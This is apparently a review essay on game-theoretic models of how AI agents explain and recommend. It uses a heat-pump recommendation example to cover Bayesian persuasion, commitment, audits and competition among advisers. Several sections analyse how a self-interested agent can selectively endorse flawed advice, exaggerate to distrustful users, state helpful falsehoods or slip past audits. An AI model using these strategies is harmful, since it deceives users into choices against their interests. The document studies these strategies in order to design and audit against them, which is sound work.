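An explanation can make the user's beliefs more accurate without improving the user's choice. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, therefore have the agent maximise what the user gets from acting. If $\alpha_0(a\mid m)$ is the probability that a literal user takes action $a$ after explanation $m$, the agent's choice becomes

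$$\sigma_1(m\mid t)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\Big[\sum_a\alpha_0(a\mid m)\,v(t,a)-c(m)\Big]\Big).$$

In their account, the type is a causal situation, which specifies which factors were present and how they produce the outcome. "Because X" is true when X was one of the actual causes. An explanation's value is how much better a pragmatic user does in the true situation after hearing it than with no explanation. This value can be negative, in which case the agent should have given no explanation.

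In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He doesn't know whether only thatch causes fires, only drought does, either is enough, or both are needed, and considers all four equally likely. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him, while keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. In fact both factors are needed. Citing the thatch and citing the drought would each eliminate one false possibility, so they are equally informative, but only the thatch matters to Bob's decision.

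Harding and colleagues conclude that the thatch is the better cause to cite. They are right, but only if Bob sometimes picks the worse option. With these payoffs, a Bob who always picked the better option would replace his roof after either explanation or none. A literal Bob who chooses less strictly, with $\beta = 1$, replaces it 62% of the time with no explanation, 73% after hearing about the thatch, and 58% after hearing about the drought.

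To apply the same rule to the heat pump, suppose the agent and the literal user both maximise strictly, detail takes an effort of 0.2, and the agent can also warn, with the same effort, that the figures favour the cheaper pump. At $p=0.6$ the user would follow a brief explanation, so the agent is brief when the recommendation is sound and gives the warning when it is flawed. At $p=0.4$ the user would decline after a brief explanation, so the agent gives the detailed case for a sound recommendation and is brief about a flawed one. The agent makes an effort only when this would change the user's decision. A pragmatic user at $p=0.6$ can then conclude from a brief explanation that the recommendation is sound, although in the separating equilibrium of the strategic game a brief explanation meant that it was flawed.

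### Why some causes get cited

An explanation can help even when it tells the user nothing new. In another example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet his friends Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Charlie is also cross with him for forgetting Charlie's birthday. The right apology is worth 1 to Bob and the wrong one −1, and Alice has time to name only one cause.

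A literal Bob would learn nothing from "Because you were late", so his expected payoff would stay at 0. "Because you forgot the birthday" would lead him to apologise for both, so Alice says this whenever it is true. A pragmatic Bob who hears only about his lateness can infer that the birthday isn't an issue and make the right apology. Hearing a cause he already knew about therefore raises his payoff from 0 to 1.

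Often the agent doesn't know what decision the user faces. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game". The agent imagines that the user must choose one factor to change in randomly drawn circumstances, and scores a point if the change reverses the outcome. Suppose 20% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 70% of the time.

| How fires start | Changing the roof reverses the outcome | Changing the drought reverses the outcome | The agent cites |
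|---|---|---|---|
| Thatch and drought are both needed | 70% of the time | 20% of the time | thatch, the unusual cause |
| Either is enough | 30% of the time | 80% of the time | drought, the common cause |

If the outcome requires both the roof and the drought, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought. Experiments have found the same pattern in the causes that people cite. Miller's survey reported that people prefer unusual causes, and this account predicts when that preference should reverse. It also predicts that a user who is told the unusual cause can infer that both causes were needed, and people do draw that kind of inference.

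### Repairing the user's picture of the world

Harding and colleagues take it as given what the user knows. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the agent has to work this out, partly from the question itself. A user who asks "why?" has presumably seen something that their picture of the world made unlikely, and the events they did not ask about were presumably no surprise. The agent uses both clues to infer where that picture is wrong, and then chooses an explanation to correct it. The value of explanation $m$ is

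$$V(m)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,P(e_k\mid w_m)\Big],$$

where $e_0$ is the event in question, $e_1,e_2,\dots$ are later events, and $w_m$ is the user's picture of the world after hearing $m$. The discount $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives less weight to confusion further in the future. The agent subtracts a cost for length and a "social cost" for telling users what they already know, which can sound condescending.

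Chandra and colleagues tested the model in an imaginary town with two shops, a bank and a cash machine. Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack, but a street may be closed for a parade, she may need cash, one shop may be closed, or the bank workers may be on strike. When Bob asks why they are going this way, Alice can mention any of these facts. The researchers recruited 100 people to choose her explanations in 15 such scenarios and compared their choices with those of the full model and versions with one part removed.

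| Version of the model | Share of variation in people's choices explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 88% |
| Alice assumes that Bob knows of nothing unusual | 86% |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 81% |
| No social cost, one more round of reasoning | 73% |
| No social cost | 51% |

The social cost matters because without it the model often has Alice add true but pointless remarks, such as that the main street is open, which people almost never did. Inferring what Bob believes is the theory's central idea, but it added little in this test. It did have a visible effect in individual scenarios, where people took account of what Bob had seen earlier without asking about it. The participants chose explanations for a fictional listener, so the results describe what people consider a good explanation, and nobody measured whether such explanations work. Chandra and colleagues have also built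 a tool that answers programmers' questions about surprising results in JavaScript by inferring which misconception would have led them to expect something else.

Judging whether an explanation worked requires a measure of understanding. Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, define effectiveness as the user's understanding after an explanation minus their understanding before it. They calculate understanding by multiplying five factors, so a user who scores zero on any of them counts as understanding nothing. The factors are: whether users report that they understand (1 or 0), how compactly they store what they know, how well it connects with their other knowledge, how well they use it in tests, and how much of the relevant information they have. They would call an agent an explainer rather than a deceiver only if it expects effectiveness to be positive.

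The measure requires the length of the shortest program that could produce a given piece of information, which no algorithm can compute in general, so it can't be used as it stands. Its first factor can also make a good explanation count as harmful. Suppose a user wrongly believes they fully understand how heat pumps work, and a good explanation shows them how much they were missing. If they now report that they don't understand, their score falls to zero, even though they know more than before.

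### When helpful explanations are false

So far the agent has said only true things. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) removes that restriction to see what a speaker who cares only about the listener's choices would say. In its game, "signaling bandits", each object is worth the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. For example, green is worth 2, blue −2 and a circle 1. The listener has to pick one of three objects without knowing these values, and the speaker can state a value for one colour or shape. The listener believes whatever the speaker says.

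Sumers and colleagues simulated three kinds of speaker. The first tries to give the listener accurate beliefs, the second tries to get the listener to choose the best object, and the third maximises the listener's expected reward, as in the account by Harding and colleagues. The speakers considered only the three objects on offer in some simulations and all nine possible objects in others. The last column of the table shows how well the resulting beliefs served the listener across all 84 possible sets of three.

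| Speaker's aim | Objects considered | True statements | Listener picks the best object | Reward from the objects on offer | Average reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | – | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best choice | three on offer | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| High reward | three on offer | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| The best choice | all nine | 44% | 57% | – | 0.75 |
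| High reward | all nine | 53% | 63% | – | 0.95 |

Speakers who considered only the three objects on offer made false statements about two-thirds of the time. For example, if the best object was a circle, they might falsely say that circles were worth 2. Such statements more than doubled the listener's immediate reward but left the listener with false beliefs that led to slightly worse choices elsewhere. An assistant that exaggerates a pump's savings so that the user buys the right one would have a similar effect if the user also relied on that figure to decide about insulation.

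The disadvantage elsewhere is small, and it depends on the speakers maximising reward only approximately. When speakers who considered only the three objects maximised it perfectly, they still made false statements more than half the time, but the average reward across all sets rose to about 0.7, above the accurate speaker's 0.54. The accurate speaker is easy to beat because it picks a true statement at random, even if it is irrelevant. The speaker that maximised reward perfectly and considered all nine objects did best. It always told the truth, and the average reward was 1.28.

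Such falsehoods, permissible or not, work only on a listener who takes them literally. A pragmatic user who knew that the agent exaggerated would discount its figures, much as users in Crawford and Sobel's model stop believing an agent that always asks for a larger pump. Sumers and colleagues note that they studied only literal listeners. They also show that all three speakers behave identically in simpler games such as a Lewis game, where one action is right and all the others are worth nothing.

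### Shared interests still leave several equilibria

Defenders of the strategic view can reply that goodwill alone doesn't determine what each explanation signals. In the heat pump example at $p=0.6$, suppose the agent's payoff is the user's payoff minus the agent's own effort, and the agent can give only the brief or the detailed explanation. If the user follows the recommendation after a brief explanation, the agent has no reason to put 0.2 of effort into detail for a sound recommendation, and it can't truthfully give detail for a flawed one. The pooling equilibrium therefore survives and gives the user 0.2, while the separating equilibrium, which also survives, would give the user 0.6.

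De Jaegher and van Rooij (2011), in *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests*, find that refinements are often worse at selecting the efficient equilibrium when interests coincide than when they conflict. In one of their examples, a driver can flash her headlights at an oncoming car. Flashing takes a little effort and speed checks are rare, so both drivers would do best if a flash meant a speed check ahead. But in another equilibrium, a flash means that the road is clear, and most drivers flash most of the time.

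If an uninformed driver would drive fast, the intuitive criterion leads to the efficient code, because only someone who has seen a speed check would gain by flashing. But if fines are so high that an uninformed driver would slow down, only someone who has seen a clear road would gain by flashing, and the criterion leads to the wasteful code. De Jaegher and van Rooij report an experiment in which people used the efficient code even in the second case. They suggest that its efficiency made it focal, meaning that it stood out and people expected each other to choose it.

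The cooperative answer is that explanations, unlike flashing headlights, consist of words that already have meanings. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, build this answer into an equilibrium model. They point out that two people could refer to a blue colour chip as "purple" and a purple one as "green" and understand each other perfectly, but that strangers would never settle on this code. In their model, each side maximises its expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from the usual meanings:

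$$\tilde u_i=\bar u_i-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is how player $i$ uses or interprets words, $\tau_i$ is the default, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty.

This model can also explain a contrast that the basic RSA model cannot. "I got the car to start" suggests some difficulty, whereas "I started the car" does not. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, describe such cases as a challenge to RSA and similar models. If both sentences are literally true of both situations, a literal listener learns the same from each, so the speaker's choice depends only on effort and reveals nothing about the situation. Jacob and colleagues' model correctly assigns the longer sentence to the unusual situation. The practical gain is small, because in four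 simple reference games its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's graded judgements, compared with 0.95 for RSA. Their algorithm is guaranteed to approach a set of equilibria, in a looser sense than Nash's, but not a particular one.

Usual meanings rule out perverse codes, but not the pooling equilibrium in the heat-pump example, where every explanation is literally true. An agent that strictly maximises the user's payoff would even produce this equilibrium, because a literal user at $p=0.6$ already follows the recommendation after a brief explanation. The cooperative view therefore gives a good outcome here only if the agent aims at accurate beliefs, as in the first calculation, or warns the user when the recommendation is flawed.

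### A user who doubts the agent's goodwill

The more serious objection is that in the standard RSA model, the user is certain that the agent is trying to help, whereas a wary user wants to know whether it is. Harding and colleagues assume a perfectly cooperative speaker and say that future work could drop the assumption. Cope and McBurney go further and say it should be challenged, since participants may have ulterior motives.

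One answer is that many settings are cooperative enough, such as debugging, the purpose of the JavaScript tool. The other is to let the user reason about the agent's motives. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank's review of RSA, describes extensions in which the listener infers the speaker's goals along with the meaning.

The heat-pump example illustrates such an extension. Let $p=0.4$, and suppose that the user can't check explanations and that detail takes no effort. With probability $g$ the agent is cooperative and gives the detailed explanation only when the recommendation is sound. Otherwise it wants the user to follow every recommendation, so it always gives detail. Out of 100 recommendations, 40 sound ones and $60(1-g)$ flawed ones come with detail. The user should follow a recommendation that comes with detail if the sound ones outnumber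 the flawed ones, which requires $g$ to be above one third.

If nine in ten agents are cooperative, the user gets 0.34, compared with 0.4 if all of them were. The other agents get their way every time, but only because users have learned from the cooperative ones to trust detail. If fewer than one in three is cooperative, users ignore detail, so even a cooperative agent can't help them by giving it. Including the agent's motives in its type turns the cooperative model into a signalling game, in which the user's trust and the agents' behaviour form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

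## The design view: fix the explanation policy in advance

In the last example, each agent learned whether its recommendation was sound and then decided what to say. A deployed assistant needn't work that way. Its developer trains, tests and releases it, and the same system then answers everyone. On the design view, what matters is therefore which explanation policy the developer chooses, because the agent is then committed to it.

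### What commitment changes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard model, in which the agent announces its strategy $\sigma$ to the user before nature draws the type, and must then follow that strategy.

In a PBE, $\sigma$ must be optimal for each type separately, so a flawed agent will copy a sound one whenever it gains by doing so. With commitment, $\sigma$ only has to maximize the agent's average payoff across types. The agent commits to $\sigma$ before learning its type and can't change it after learning that it is flawed.

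The user also has a simpler problem, an ordinary decision with known probabilities. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore call the setting "effectively nonstrategic". Babbling equilibria disappear, since a user who knows that the words vary with the facts has no reason to ignore them. Off-path beliefs no longer matter, because the user knows which explanations the policy can produce. The solution must still be an equilibrium in the sense that the user would respond sensibly to any policy the agent might have announced. If the user is indifferent between two actions, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the user takes the one the agent prefers.

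### The recommendation example with a committed agent

Take the cheap-talk version of the example at $p=0.4$, in which explanations took no effort and the user declined everything.

Now let the agent commit to giving the detailed explanation with probability $s$ when the recommendation is sound and $f$ when it is flawed. The user follows a recommendation with a detailed explanation if it is at least as likely to be sound as flawed, that is, if $0.4s\ge0.6f$. To maximize $0.4s+0.6f$ under this constraint, the agent sets $s=1$ and $f=\tfrac23$. Out of 100 recommendations, 40 are sound and detailed, 40 are flawed and detailed, and 20 are flawed and brief. The user follows the 80 detailed ones.

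| Policy at $p=0.4$ | User follows | Agent's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | never | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The agent's best policy | 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0 |

No policy can do better for the agent. The user's posteriors must average 0.4, and the user follows only at posteriors of at least 0.5, so the user can follow at most 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an agent can't gain more in other communication games with the same underlying payoffs than it can with commitment, so the 80% limit also applies to an agent that can't commit.

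Each explanation is given as often as in the earlier game without a pure equilibrium. In that game, users followed only half of the detailed explanations, because flawed agents would otherwise have given more of them. Fixing the policy in advance prevents this, so users can follow all the detailed explanations.

The user understands all this and follows anyway. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result to a judge, who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. In both examples, and more generally, the user is certain that an action is right when it is the one the agent least wants, but is only just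 willing to take the action the agent wants.

At $p=0.6$ the agent's best policy is to reveal nothing, since the user already follows every recommendation. This gives the agent 1 and the user 0.2, while full disclosure would give each 0.6. So the user gains nothing at either prior from the policy a self-interested agent would choose.

A developer that cares somewhat about users may choose no better a policy than one that doesn't care about them at all. Suppose the developer adds the user's payoff to its own with a weight $w$. Each flawed recommendation that a user follows then adds 1 to the developer's payoff and subtracts $w$. The developer chooses full disclosure if $w$ is above 1, but if $w$ is 0.9, it chooses the same policy as it would if $w$ were 0.

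The agent's gain also depends on the user having a yes-or-no choice. If the user instead spent an amount proportional to the posterior, the agent's average payoff would be proportional to the average posterior, which is 0.4 under every policy. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, points out that commitment does little for a sender who only wants the receiver's opinion to be high, but helps one who needs to get that opinion over a threshold and has a good idea of where the threshold is.

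### When explaining takes effort

*Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) adds commitment to the ordinary signalling game, in which messages can directly affect payoffs. Its main example is an organisation that would rather dismiss a complaint and face a boycott than put things right. Without commitment, the organisation dismisses every complaint. If it can commit to a policy in advance, and valid complaints are neither too common nor too rare, it upholds some of the valid ones because this makes its dismissals believable enough to prevent a boycott.

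In the original recommendation example, where writing a detailed explanation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 for a sound recommendation and 1.2 for a flawed one, commitment makes detail a sign of a flawed recommendation. At $p=0.4$ the agent's best policy is to be brief about all the sound recommendations and two-thirds of the flawed ones, and detailed about the rest. The user now declines after a detailed explanation and follows every brief recommendation. The agent gets 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56 on average, compared with 0.32 in the separating equilibrium, while the user gets 0 instead of 0.4.

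The agent wastes effort on the worst advice because it has no easier way in this game to say "don't buy". If it could send that message without effort, it would get 0.8. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr find a similar reversal in a model where an analyst rates financial assets for a mix of sophisticated and naive investors. Under some conditions, the analyst's best policy inverts the ratings' usual meanings.

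### Policies simple enough to state

A policy of endorsing flawed recommendations two times in three is hard to announce and harder to check. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, doubt that anyone could credibly commit to such a random rule, and ask how much a designer loses by using a plain rule instead. They use "explainable" to describe the policy, not the messages it produces. For example, a rule for assigning letter grades can be explainable even if the grades themselves explain nothing about the students.

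In the basic model, the type is a number between 0 and 1, and the designer's payoff depends only on the average type that the user infers from the message. An explainable policy divides the range into consecutive intervals and reports which one contains the type. It involves no randomness, and it never gives a high type and a low type the same message unless all the types between them get it too.

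Their example of a policy that breaks this rule comes from a school whose students' marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A good company hires graduates with an expected mark of at least 80, and each such hire is worth 1 to the school. A lesser company hires those with an expected mark from 40 up to 80, and each of these is worth 0.9. The school's best policy gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. Including the few very weak students brings the average for an A down to exactly 80, and removing them from the B group raises its average to 40. The school gets an average of 0.925 per student. No real school would adopt this policy, and one that did would gain little, because giving an A to everyone above 80 and a B to everyone else yields 0.92.

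The loss can be much larger. Chen and colleagues prove that the best explainable policy always gives the designer at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted policy with the same number of messages, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed in every case. When all types are equally likely, they raise this guarantee to two-thirds, but only if either the designer's payoff is always 0 or 1 and there are at least four messages, or the explainable policy may use 50% more messages than the unrestricted one. *No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) settled the remaining cases a few weeks later. With equally likely types and the same number of messages for both policies, the highest guaranteed fraction is one-half for two messages and two-thirds for three or more.

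A simple case shows why the fraction can't exceed two-thirds. Suppose the designer gets 1 if the user infers an average of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and 0 otherwise. A random policy can always produce one of these averages, but an explainable policy needs intervals centred on them. Without overlapping, such intervals can cover at most two-thirds of the range.

Finding the best explainable policy is also difficult. Chen and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A policy that guarantees half the unrestricted payoff is much easier to compute, at least when payoffs are reasonably well-behaved.

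All these fractions measure the designer's payoff, so a loss for the designer may be a gain for the user. In the recommendation example at $p=0.4$, a ban on random policies would force the agent to choose between saying nothing useful and disclosing everything. It would disclose everything, which halves its payoff to 0.4 and raises the user's from 0 to 0.4. But the agent could easily evade the ban if some flawed recommendations were worse than others. It could endorse every pump except the worst fifth, a rule that involves no randomness and still leads the user to follow the recommendation 80% of the time.

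### Explanations that leave nobody worse off

A designer could instead aim for explanations that never lead a user to act against their own interests. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studies this aim for systems that score people. For example, an insurer's model $g$ sets a customer's premium from a list of features $x_0$, and the insurer explains the result. The customer may then change some features, such as by fitting a driving monitor, and apply again. This response is non-harmful if the customer ends up at least as well off as before, counting both the new premium and the cost of the change.

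Many explanations describe a complicated model by means of a simpler one, $f$. A customer who takes $f$ at face value chooses the change that looks best according to $f$. Vo and colleagues prove that if such an explanation is to be safe for customers with any possible costs, it must satisfy

$$f(x_0)-f(x)\le g(x_0)-g(x)$$

for every change $x$ that would really lower the premium. In words, it must not overstate the saving. Suppose the explanation implies that the device will save €100 when it will really save €40. A customer for whom fitting it costs €60 would go ahead and lose €20. Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, because it says nothing about changes that would really raise the premium.

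The safer alternative is to recommend a specific change and state the premium that would follow. The customer can compare the saving with the cost of the change and refuse if it isn't worth it. Such recommendations include counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have led to a different decision. Recommendations can also produce any non-harmful response that another kind of explanation could. If a general account of the model would lead a customer to fit the device and come out ahead, the insurer can recommend the device instead, and the customer will accept.

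However, the insurer must know which change to recommend. Two customers with the same features but different costs might respond differently to a general account, whereas a policy based on those features would recommend the same change to both. Vo and colleagues therefore assume that people with the same features respond alike to the same explanation. They suggest that insurers could make this assumption more accurate by first asking customers about their preferences.

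The researchers simulated 100 customers whose premium depended on one feature, and compared recommendations with two kinds of simplified model. A Taylor expansion, which approximates the model with a simple curve near the customer's current position, misled 49% of customers into making themselves worse off. LIME, a popular method that fits a straight line near the same position, misled 95%. The recommendations misled nobody, even though the researchers generated them at random.

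That last result shows that the no-harm standard is easy to meet. A random recommendation is harmless because the customer can ignore it, but it may be useless. The guarantee also assumes that the stated premium is correct and that customers who refuse the recommendation don't try something else.

The heat-pump agent's best policy shows why it matters that the stated premium is certain. That policy also amounts to recommending an action that the user willingly takes, but the outcome is uncertain. Of every 100 users, 40 buy the wrong pump and lose 1 each. Users break even only on average, whereas Vo and colleagues require each person to break even.

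### Several advisers with different biases

If no single developer will choose a good policy, competition might force one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model several AI providers that each commit to a rule for conversing with users. The user learns the rules, talks to the agents and then acts. No agent has to share the user's aims, but some weighted average of the agents' payoffs must come close to the user's payoff. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$, the condition is

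$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,u_i(t,a)+c-v(t,a)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every type } t \text{ and action } a.$$

For example, suppose a user is certain to buy one of two heat pumps. Two agents each get the user's payoff plus a commission of 1, which one earns only on the premium pump and the other only on the basic pump. The average of their payoffs is the user's payoff plus a constant ½, so $\varepsilon=0$. If the user could also buy nothing, both agents would want a sale, and $\varepsilon$ would be at least ¼. In the recommendation example, where every agent gets 1 for a sale whether or not the pump is right, no average of the agents' payoffs is close to the user's payoff plus a constant.

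Collina and colleagues prove that if one perfectly aligned agent could lead the user to the best action, the user gets within $2\varepsilon$ of the payoff from that action in every Nash equilibrium among the agents.

1. Imagine that one agent switches to the rule a perfectly aligned agent would use. The user then learns the best action and takes it, whichever agent made the switch.
2. In equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so each likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome in which the user acts perfectly.
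3. The same must therefore hold for any weighted average of their payoffs. One such average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff, apart from a constant, so the user can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off in equilibrium.

Nobody needs to know the weights for this to work. By a related theorem, a user who tries out all the agents and then uses only the best one gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned agent would provide, even if that agent couldn't always convey the best action.

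This result is more optimistic than Kartik, Lee and Suen's finding that adding a second agent with the opposite bias can leave the user slightly worse off. In their model, agents lost something by disclosing evidence and couldn't commit to a rule in advance, whereas here they lose nothing by talking and each agent's rule is fixed.

To find out whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would. They treated these scores as the user's preferences and created 100 slightly different advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. When they used people's average film ratings as the user's preferences, the reduction was 71% with weights that added up to 1, but a simple average did worse than the best single adviser. In a test with opinion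 polls, combinations of up to nine language models generally matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

These tests support the assumption only in part. The researchers measured average error, while the theorem requires a close match for every outcome that could arise in the relevant equilibria. They also tested competition by computing equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually well above it. Adding a second adviser usually raised the payoff significantly. However, the advisers in these games were represented by tables of payoffs, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not draw correct conclusions from what they hear.

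### A user who starts from a different belief

So far the agent and the user have shared a prior and the user has applied Bayes' rule. Brown and Nadendla (2020), in *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State*, drop both assumptions. The user has a belief $q$ about the rewards of the available options, and the agent has a more accurate one. The agent reports a belief $\pi$, which need not be its own, and the user mixes the two:

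$$\phi=\alpha\,\pi+(1-\alpha)\,q.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the user's trust in the agent. The user then takes the option with the highest expected reward under $\phi$.

Both sides want a high reward in this model, but distrust still gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the user thinks the premium pump would leave them €100 worse off than the basic one, while the agent correctly expects it to leave them €50 better off. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, an honest report leaves the user expecting a loss of €25, so they buy the basic pump. To change the decision, the agent must claim an advantage of at least €100, or at least €300 with $\alpha=\tfrac14$.

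The exaggeration works because this user discounts every report by the same fraction and never asks how the agent chose what to report. A user who knew the agent's policy would not be misled. Alonso and Câmara (2016) study persuasion when the two sides start from different beliefs in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*.

The committed example also changes when the user and the agent have different priors. Suppose 40% of recommendations are sound, but a wary user thinks only 30% are. If the agent keeps endorsing two-thirds of its flawed recommendations, the user's posterior after a detailed explanation is 0.39, and the user declines. An agent that knows this will endorse only three in seven flawed recommendations, which is just enough to raise this user's posterior to one half. Out of every 100 recommendations, the user then follows all 40 sound ones and about 26 of the 60 flawed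 ones, for an average payoff of 0.14, compared with 0 under the correct prior. A user who thinks 60% of recommendations are sound will follow them all without any evidence, and lose 0.2 on average. Mild excess suspicion therefore protects the user from an agent that adapts its policy to the user's beliefs.

### Whether the user can know the policy

In practice, users see one explanation at a time and usually don't find out what the agent would have said in a different case, so they rarely see its policy. If a user can't tell whether the agent endorses two-thirds of its flawed recommendations or all of them, the agent does better by endorsing them all. A user who expects this ignores every explanation, and the game is cheap talk again. Little considers full commitment a stretch for most communication between individuals, and doubts that politicians could commit not to exaggerate during a campaign.

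Software seems to answer half of this objection. Collina and colleagues argue that a language model's weights commit the provider to a way of conversing, because they are expensive to train and stay fixed after release. They add that this commitment weakens as agents retain more information between sessions and adapt over time. But fixed weights only stop the policy from changing. Users still have to learn what the policy is, and in this game-theoretic model they learn it only indirectly, from knowing which product they are using and how it has behaved before.

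An audit could supply the missing knowledge, and Kamenica and Gentzkow describe institutions that already do something similar. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, so readers know what the trial was meant to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the agent doesn't have to promise to report every result. If the user knows which test the agent ran and can verify its reports, the possible outcomes are the same as with full commitment, because the user can draw conclusions when the agent reports nothing.

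Some policies are much easier to audit than others. If an agent promises never to endorse a flawed recommendation, one such endorsement shows that it broke the promise. If it announces that it endorses two in three flawed recommendations, an auditor who examines 100 of them should expect about 67 endorsements, give or take five. An agent that secretly endorsed three in four would average 75, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Its users would lose by following it. Both audits require someone to establish which recommendations were flawed.

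Commitment doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that one time in ten the agent can ignore its policy, and that it then endorses whatever it is recommending. It can compensate by endorsing 63% of flawed recommendations the rest of the time instead of 67%, so the user sees the same overall behaviour. Little uses this kind of argument to defend models with full commitment. The argument is less reassuring for users. Under a policy of full disclosure, the agent already endorses no flawed recommendations, so it cannot compensate for the same lapses, and they would reduce the user's payoff from 0.4 to 0.34.

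Reputation could replace commitment if users learn how past advice turned out. Suppose every buyer publishes whether the pump was right, and all later users ignore an agent that has ever endorsed a wrong one. An agent with a full-disclosure policy and a flawed recommendation can gain 1 by endorsing it, but then loses an average of 0.4 on each later user. Honesty is the better strategy if the agent values each user at least 5/7 as much as the one before, which is plausible for a firm with steady customers but not for one about to leave the market. Little reports several models in which repeated dealings lead to persuasion, and in special cases to nearly the same behaviour as commitment. He warns that such results may justify assuming commitment without showing that commitment is what makes real persuasion work. The results also depend on feedback, and a household that buys one heat pump may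 never learn how the other would have performed.

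## Whether people draw the inferences that equilibrium requires

In the separating equilibrium of the recommendation example, a user who sees only the efficiency rating should decline. To conclude this, the user must know that the agent gains from a sale, have the right prior for how often its advice is sound, realise that a sound agent would have worked out the running costs, and combine all this by Bayes' rule. PBE assumes that users do this and that the agent can rely on their doing so.

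People who build systems for real users often drop the assumption that users draw the inferences equilibrium requires. They record how people respond to different messages, fit a model to those responses, and have the agent send whichever message the model predicts will work best. The users being modelled can be biased or careless, as long as the bias is predictable.

### An agent that learns how people respond

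In *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives*, Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2013) tried both approaches on 713 people recruited online. Their agent has more information than the user, but its information is still incomplete. It can withhold information but can't say anything false, and it commits to a disclosure rule in advance, as in the design view.

The best rule is hard to find because a small change in the user's belief can switch their choice from one action to another. Azaria and colleagues avoid this problem by defining each message by the response it should produce. In a routing task, for example, one message might be meant to send drivers in a hurry to the toll road and everyone else to the free one. For each message, a set of linear inequalities requires every type of user to like the action intended for them at least as much as any other. The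 agent then maximises its expected payoff subject to these inequalities. It never needs more messages than it has possible observations, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of user types. With three roads and five possible meeting times, there are already $3^5=243$ patterns of response.

The alternative is a model of the user learned from data. In the routing task, it gives road $h$ the value

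$$\bar u(h)=\alpha_d\,\text{time}(h)+\alpha_c\,\text{toll}(h)+\alpha_{\text{traffic}(h)},$$

with a separate weight for each of three levels of traffic. The probability that a driver chooses $h$ after message $m$ is then

$$P(h\mid m)=\frac{e^{\mathbb E[\bar u(h)\mid m]}}{\sum_{h'}e^{\mathbb E[\bar u(h')\mid m]}}.$$

The first formula lets drivers care about things that don't affect their earnings, such as sitting in traffic. The second lets them make mistakes, though less often when one road is much better. Earlier participants' choices determine the five weights.

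Drivers could take a free road, a $4 toll road or an $8 one. The trip took 3 minutes in flowing traffic, 9 in heavy traffic and 18 in a jam, and a driver earned $23 minus $1 for every minute late. (The printed formula leaves out the toll, but the paper's account of a rational driver makes sense only if drivers paid it.) In the first version, the traffic centre (the agent) earned most when drivers took the $8 road in flowing traffic. In the second, it earned 1 if the driver chose the most expensive of the roads with the least traffic, and 0 otherwise.

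In the other task, about supply and demand, a seller decided how many sandwiches to prepare for a conference and sold one for $1 to each person who came, while stocks lasted. The agent was the conference organiser, who had an attendance forecast that was usually right. The organiser mostly wanted the seller to prepare too many sandwiches in the first version and too few in the second. The first version of each task provided the data for the learned model, and the second was used to compare the two agents.

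| Task | Agent's model of the user | Participants | Agent's average payoff | Payoff expected from rational users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, first version | rational | 173 | 0.230 | 0.105 |
| Roads, second version | rational | 102 | 0.319 | – |
| Roads, second version | learned | 119 | 0.431 | – |
| Sandwiches, first version | rational | 100 | 0.260 | 0.299 |
| Sandwiches, second version | rational | 106 | 0.715 | – |
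| Sandwiches, second version | learned | 113 | 0.728 | – |

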